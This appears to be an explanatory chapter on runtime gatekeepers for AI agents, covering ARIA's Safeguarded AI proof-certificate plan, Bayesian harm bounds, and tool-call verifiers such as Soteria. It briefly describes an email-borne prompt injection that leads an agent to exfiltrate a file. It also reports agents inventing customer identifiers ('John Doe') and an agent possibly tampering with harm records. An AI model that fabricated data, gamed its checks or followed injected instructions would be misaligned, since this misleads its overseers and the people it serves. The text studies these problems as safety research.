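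A harder question is whether to count future benefits. Some people argue for putting automated cars on the road before anyone has shown that they are safe enough, because the experience would make roads safer sooner. Strigini points out that this raises an ethical question about transferring risk between current and future users. In the rule, the benefit would count as a very large cost of refusing, based on a forecast that no operating data can yet confirm. If a regulator accepts it, the safety case should state the forecast as an assumption and set a date for checking it, so that the permission can lapse if the improvement does not happen.

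## AI agents: a gatekeeper that checks each action against a world model

The threshold rule for permitting an action depends on the probability that the action would cause harm. Engineers can study beforehand the few manoeuvres that a delivery robot repeats, but an AI agent that manages an electricity grid or a company's accounts may take actions that nobody has tried. Some researchers therefore want software to calculate the probability of harm for each action from a world model, an explicit representation of the environment that predicts an action's effects.

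### The parts of the gatekeeper

The best-known plan of this kind comes from Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds ambitious research and has put £59 million into a programme called Safeguarded AI. Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's founding document, proposed a "gatekeeper" with three parts:

- A world model describes how the environment can behave. It allows for events with known probabilities and for unknowns to which nobody can assign a probability.
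- A safety specification defines harm and sets a limit on how likely it may be.
- A proof certificate is a proof that the AI system meets the specification in the world model, written so that a simple program can check it.

Dalrymple's example of a specification is

P(someone is harmed who would be unharmed if the AI did nothing) < 10⁻⁴

Comparing an action with doing nothing avoids blaming the AI for accidents that would have happened anyway. This comparison requires the model to simulate the futures with and without the action under the same weather and equipment failures, as in a structural causal model.

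The certificate separates finding a proof from checking it. People can let a powerful AI they don't trust search for the proof, because a small, verified checker will reject any invalid step. A proof can cover a controller's behaviour from every plausible starting condition, which no finite set of tests can do. Engineers could obtain one such proof before deployment. Dalrymple also describes a version that checks every action during operation, which is a form of runtime certification.

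### Switching off a gas plant

Suppose an agent runs a regional grid and proposes to switch off a gas plant for an hour because the wind is strong. All the numbers here are invented. Without the plant, the region has 100 megawatts (MW) to spare and a battery that can supply another 150 MW. Homes lose power if more than 250 MW of other generation fails within the hour. The specification allows at most a 1 in 10,000 chance that the decision causes a power cut.

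1. The gatekeeper enters the proposal, the weather and the state of the grid into the world model. The forecast is uncertain, so the model gives a range for the probability of losing more than 250 MW, from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 20,000.
2. An AI searches for a proof that the probability stays below the limit for every wind model in the approved range, and the checker verifies the proof.
3. The gatekeeper checks that a backup controller could still recover after the action. The gas plant takes 30 minutes to restart, and covering a shortage of 150 MW for that long takes 75 megawatt-hours (MWh). The battery holds 120.
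4. Both checks pass, so the agent may switch off the plant.

If a storm front raised the upper end of the range to 1 in 2,000, no valid proof would exist and the gatekeeper would refuse. It would also refuse if the battery held only 40 MWh, which would last 16 minutes, or if the search for a proof ran out of time. After a refusal, the backup controller takes over and keeps the gas plant running. The check on the previous action already showed that the backup can very probably reach a safe state from the current state. Because each permitted action preserves a fallback for the next one, Dalrymple notes, engineers can prove the whole sequence safe by induction.

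The limit must specify a time period as well as a probability. If the agent made one decision an hour, each with the maximum allowed 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a power cut, the chance of at least one power cut in a year would be 58%. To keep the yearly chance below 1 in 10,000, the limit for each decision would have to be about 1 in 88 million. A certificate could prove that such a bound follows from the wind model, but not that the wind model is that accurate.

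### When several theories fit the data

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) accounts for this uncertainty about the model by treating each candidate world model as a theory and using Bayes' rule to update its probability as data arrive. The guard blocks an action if any sufficiently plausible theory predicts too high a probability of harm.

Suppose the grid agent wants to install new software on every wind turbine, and the limit on the probability of harm is 1%.

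| Theory | Probability of the theory, given the data | Probability of harm if it is true |
|---|---|---|
| The update works as it did in tests | 90% | 0.1% |
| Older turbines react badly | 9% | 2% |
| All the turbines restart at once | 1% | 60% |

The weighted average is 0.87%, so a guard that used the average would permit the update. Bengio and colleagues instead use the highest probability of harm among the plausible theories. They rank the theories from most to least probable and count a theory as plausible if its probability is at least α times the combined probability of that theory and all those ranked above it. With α = 0.05, the second theory qualifies, because 9% is more than 0.05 × 99%, but the third does not. The bound is therefore 2%, and the guard blocks the update. With an α just below 0.005, the third theory also qualifies, and the bound rises to 60%.

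The choice of α determines what the guard can guarantee. Bengio and colleagues prove that if α is less than δ times the probability assigned to the true theory before any data arrived, the true theory stays in the plausible set at every step with probability at least 1 − δ. As long as it does, the true probability of harm cannot exceed the bound. If the true theory was initially assigned a probability of 10% and the engineers want 95% confidence, α has to be below 0.005. At 0.05 the guard still refuses this update, but the theorem guarantees the bound with less than 50% confidence.

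The proof requires the true theory to be on the list with a starting probability above zero. A second, simpler version of the bound uses only the theory with the highest product of plausibility and harm. But that version holds only after an unspecified amount of data, and it assumes independent observations from a fixed source. An agent whose actions change what it observes would violate that assumption.

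The experiments used a game in which an agent chooses among ten options up to 25 times. Each option gives a random reward, and the game "explodes" if the reward exceeds a threshold, so the agent's goal conflicts with safety. There are 1,024 possible theories of the rewards, all equally probable at first, so 95% confidence would require α to be below about 0.00005. Over 10,000 games, guards with a very small α seldom let the game explode, but they rejected almost every action, and the agent earned little reward. With α close to 1, explosions were frequent. At intermediate values, the guard performed about as well as one that used the weighted average, sometimes better and sometimes worse.

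Even a guard given the true theory did badly with a limit of 10% per action, because 25 actions at that level would give a 93% chance of an explosion. The experiments support the mathematics but don't yet give a practical reason to prefer the new bound to a simple average. Bengio and colleagues list overcaution among the open problems, along with computing the probabilities for realistic theories and stopping an agent from exploiting errors in the estimate. The agent might also tamper with the record of harm. The theories "harm occurred" and "harm was recorded" fit the data equally well until the record is first wrong, so a cautious guard has to keep both.

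### Checking the tool calls of language-model agents

Working systems already check AI agents' actions, though they use written rules instead of estimates of harm. An agent built on a language model acts through tool calls, which are requests to other software, such as "cancel reservation RES123". *AgentSpec* (2025) introduced a language for writing rules, each with a trigger, a condition and a response. For example, if the agent tries to make a payment and the amount is above a limit, the software asks the user to confirm.

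Rules that check each tool call separately miss harm that builds up over several calls. An instruction hidden in an email can lead an agent to read a private file and then send a message, even though each call may look ordinary. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) proposes checking the whole sequence of calls against formal rules, much as the rover's monitors followed paths through a fault tree.

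*The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) measured the drawbacks of checking agents' actions. Two small open models acted as customer-service agents for an airline and a shop in 2,970 simulated conversations. In some versions, the same model reviewed each action before it took effect and could send it back for revision up to three times. The study reports that this verifier intercepted up to 94% of rule-breaking actions. But in most settings the agents completed less than 5% of tasks without breaking a rule, and they used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens, the units of text that determine the computing cost.

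Adding a verifier that knew the rules raised the larger model's completion rate in the shop only from 21.2% to 21.5%. Nearly all of these completions still broke a rule, usually because the agent had invented an identifier. In one conversation without a verifier, a customer hesitated to give personal details, so the agent tried "John Doe" with the postcode 12345, and the database accepted it.

Sah and colleagues blame the poor results mainly on agents that cannot find a permitted alternative after a refusal, but the verifier also seems to have missed many violations. About 94% of this model's shop conversations contained invented data, yet the rule-aware verifier intervened only 157 times in 345 conversations. The 94% interception rate therefore cannot cover all the violations that the later audit found. The same model proposed and judged the actions, so the agent and its verifier probably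 shared mistakes, as the taxiing aircraft's network and monitor could when they used the same camera. Sah and colleagues recommend ordinary software that rejects any identifier the agent did not obtain earlier in the conversation.

Blocking an action can also help an agent finish its task. In *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026), fixed checks raised the success rate because the actions they blocked would have silently corrupted the database and made the task impossible.

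### Proving the plan before the first call

He, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Soteria*, come closer to ARIA's gatekeeper, because their system proves things about a plan before the agent acts. Suppose a customer asks to cancel a reservation. The airline allows this only within 24 hours of booking and only if no flight on the reservation has departed. The process has four steps:

1. The language model writes a plan in a formal language: look up the reservation, calculate its age, and cancel if it is at most 24 hours old.
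2. A verification program tries to prove that every path through the plan obeys the rules. The proof fails because the plan never checks for departed flights.
3. The model uses the error report to correct the plan, with up to eight retries.
4. During execution, a monitor compares each call with the history of earlier calls and blocks any that would break a rule. The agent can then return to the plan to find a permitted next step.

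Planning ahead also addresses liveness properties, which a monitor alone can't enforce. For example, one rule requires the agent to read a file back after writing it. A monitor can block a write but can't make the agent read the file later. The verifier can reject a plan that omits the read.

The researchers tested Soteria with four language models on 207 tasks. These are the results for the strongest, Claude Opus 4.6.

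| Tasks | Completed without a guard | Completed without a guard or a violation | Completed with Soteria | Cost per task, without and with Soteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline (50) | 64.0% | 52.0% | 88.0% | $0.32 and $0.80 |
| Shop (114) | 53.5% | 46.5% | 90.4% | $0.37 and $0.64 |
| Files and documents (43) | 30.2% | 11.6% | 18.6% | $0.97 and $0.43 |

Soteria had no violations with any of the models. In the same airline tests with Opus, AgentSpec's rules reduced violations only from 11 to 7. In the file and document tests, the agent completed 8 tasks with Soteria and 13 without it, although 8 of those 13 involved a violation. In the other two settings, the agent completed many more tasks with Soteria than without it.

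The absence of violations is weaker evidence than it looks, because the monitor blocks any call that would break the written formulas and the evaluation counts violations of those same formulas. A working monitor should therefore score zero. In the airline tests with a smaller model, verified plans without the monitor still left 12 violations because the agent did not always follow the plans. People wrote the 98 formulas with the help of a language model, which took a few hours for each set of tasks. While auditing the results, He and colleagues found and corrected formulas that misstated the policy and added rules that were missing. Neither the monitor nor the evaluation would have detected an agent breaking a missing rule.

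Soteria's world model describes only what each tool requires and returns. If a tool returns something its description rules out, Soteria stops. These descriptions can be enough for a reservation database, where software can look up whether a flight has departed. They don't cover whether the customer is who they claim to be, or what happens to a traveller whose ticket the agent correctly cancels. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey published three months before Soteria, found no system that reliably connected the safety of single actions with the safe completion of whole tasks at scale. Soteria narrows that gap for tasks whose rules people can write down.

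### Layers of guards

Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) argue in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* that any system that interacts effectively with the world needs a model of the relevant part of it. In a self-driving car, one AI component builds this model from sensor data and another uses it to choose actions. Conventional software can check the actions against the model, but the check is useless if the model is wrong.

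They illustrate this with the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The sensors detected the woman, who was pushing a bicycle, 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software then classified her at different times as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, and never correctly predicted her path. A guard that checked the car's path against the software's model would therefore have lacked the information it needed most, which was where she was going.

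Bloomfield and Rushby would therefore place as little trust as possible in the AI and surround it with layers of guards. Nuclear plants have a normal control system, a second system that keeps the plant within limits, and a simple, thoroughly assured shutdown system. In a car, the first two layers could use AI, preferably with different perception software, while the last would be a conventional emergency brake. As with BMW's three sensors, engineers can't simply multiply the layers' failure probabilities. The middle layer is still useful because it makes harsh emergency stops rarer. To improve the last layer, Bloomfield and Rushby suggest several simple guards, each designed for a narrow setting such as dense traffic or an open motorway, with an assured detector to choose between them.

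They also want the perception software to use the model to predict sensor readings. If a vehicle ahead suddenly disappears from view, the prediction fails, and the software can add a hidden vehicle to the model and slow down. This would not correct every blind spot. Software that cannot detect white trucks against clouds will neither predict nor detect them, so its predictions will still match its observations.

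Extending the approach to language models is harder. When a model has one job, such as assessing loans, engineers can work out the hazards from that job. For a general-purpose model, they would have to consider every use and setting. Bloomfield and Rushby see the best prospects where something independent can check the result. If an AI writes a schedule or a program, a conventional tool can test it, however the AI produced it. Proof certificates rely on the same principle. In an open conversation, the guard may need AI to understand the context, in which case the guard needs assurance too.

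In 2024, Bloomfield and Rushby attributed the unreliability of language models to their lack of an explicit model of the world, though they allowed that implicit models might emerge in training. Language models have since become far more capable, which suggests that the implicit models can be very good. But however capable the AI is, a safety case needs premises that people can examine, and they cannot yet examine most of what a language model has learned.

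### How ARIA changed its programme

ARIA has not carried out the original plan in full. The machine-learning part was to produce AI that could help write world models, search for proofs and train controllers that engineers could certify. In its call for proposals, ARIA (2025) offered a single £18 million grant for this work, with a deadline of 1 October, but it then stopped the selection. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), an interview from late November, Dalrymple said this was because general-purpose models had improved faster than expected and would probably soon have many of the necessary abilities anyway. ARIA put the money into tools for writing and checking formal models and proofs instead.

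ARIA then dropped a planned second round of projects on physical systems and turned to cybersecurity, according to its current programme page, *Safeguarded AI*. It is now spending £22 million on eight projects to test whether AI can help prove that widely used software and hardware are secure. The revised plan of May 2026, also titled *Safeguarded AI* and written by the programme's new director, Ammann, adds that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper has become less likely. The original hope was that developers would release powerful AI only behind such safeguards, but ARIA now says that progress has made this assumption outdated.

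ARIA changed course before anyone had built and tested a complete gatekeeper, so these decisions don't show that the gatekeeper fails. They do mean that its main demonstration may never take place. A proof that a firewall is correct covers a fixed program, whereas a gatekeeper has to check an agent's next action. Ammann's plan keeps a combination of controller, monitor and backup as a possible later application.

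Driving was one of the early applications. *Safe autonomous driving moves a step closer thanks to new ARIA funding* (University of York, 2025) announced a £460,000 grant to identify, in simulation, how the most advanced AI models could safely form part of a complete automated driving system. ARIA says on its programme page that existing application projects will run to their scheduled end, but the page lists no results from the driving project, so the public record shows a research aim and not yet a tested gatekeeper. The page does feature a project on pharmaceutical supply chains, whose team interviewed more than 80 specialists and built models of the supply process.

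### Can AI help build the missing model?

The main objection to a gatekeeper is that nobody can write an adequate model of an open setting, such as a city street or the internet. Dalrymple partly concedes this in the plan, which recommends starting with problems that scientists understand in principle and whose outcomes are not too sensitive to small changes. These problems should be difficult because they have many components, as a power grid does. A general assistant that emails strangers doesn't meet either of the first two conditions, because its effects depend on how those people respond.

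Dalrymple replies that people need not write the model alone. AI systems could extract equations from scientific papers, fit them to measurements and suggest corrections, which human experts would review as programmers review changes to code. This is more plausible now than in 2024, and Soteria used a language model in much the same way to draft its formulas.

But AI helps more with writing models than with checking whether they are right. If an AI suggested 10,000 changes a week and an expert could review 50 a day, reviewing them all would take 40 full-time experts. The AI might also overlook the same cause of harm when it writes the model and when it proposes an action. Both of ARIA's plans therefore include monitors that compare the model's predictions with sensor readings. Such a monitor can detect that the wind varies more than the model allows, but not a cause that has had no visible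 effect yet, like the unrecorded ice in the driving records.

An incomplete model can support a sound proof if it errs on the side of caution. To keep a drone inside a permitted area, the guard needs the drone's position and a way to turn it back, but no model of why the drone's AI would steer it out. In the grid example, engineers could assume that all the wind power might vanish at any moment. The proof would be easy to trust, but the gas plant could never switch off. Bengio and colleagues' most cautious guards had the same problem. In open settings, the objection therefore holds for detailed models that permit most useful actions, but not for coarse models that protect against a few well-defined harms.

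### Whether proof is still the limiting part

When ARIA began its programme, finding the proofs looked like a major obstacle. In November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge and Anthropic's AI, Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis in 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*. Evidently, length alone no longer stops people from relying on a proof.

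Mathematicians could rely on the proof without reading its 17 million lines because they already agreed on what the Riemann hypothesis means. They only had to check that the formal statement matched that meaning and trust the small program that checked the steps. For the gas plant, the statement includes the wind forecasts, the failure rates of the power stations, the battery's capacity and the definition of harm. Experts can read all of this and still not know whether it matches the grid. Ammann similarly writes that as verification grows, trust "concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions".

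The model and the specification are therefore probably now the limiting part for many software tasks. In Soteria's airline tests with a smaller language model, the verifier approved 65 of 68 plans within the permitted retries, but the formulas still needed correction by hand. Proofs about a neural network that controls a physical system remain difficult. Ammann warns that directly proving that such a network keeps a power grid stable may be infeasible, and suggests training a second network to supply a certificate that is easier to check. A gatekeeper may also have only seconds to obtain a proof before it must hand over to the backup controller.

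Even with faster proofs, someone also has to decide how much risk is acceptable, including whether a limit of 1 in 10,000 applies to each decision or to the whole year. The people whose electricity may fail have a stake in that choice. ARIA funds research on how affected groups could agree on such limits.
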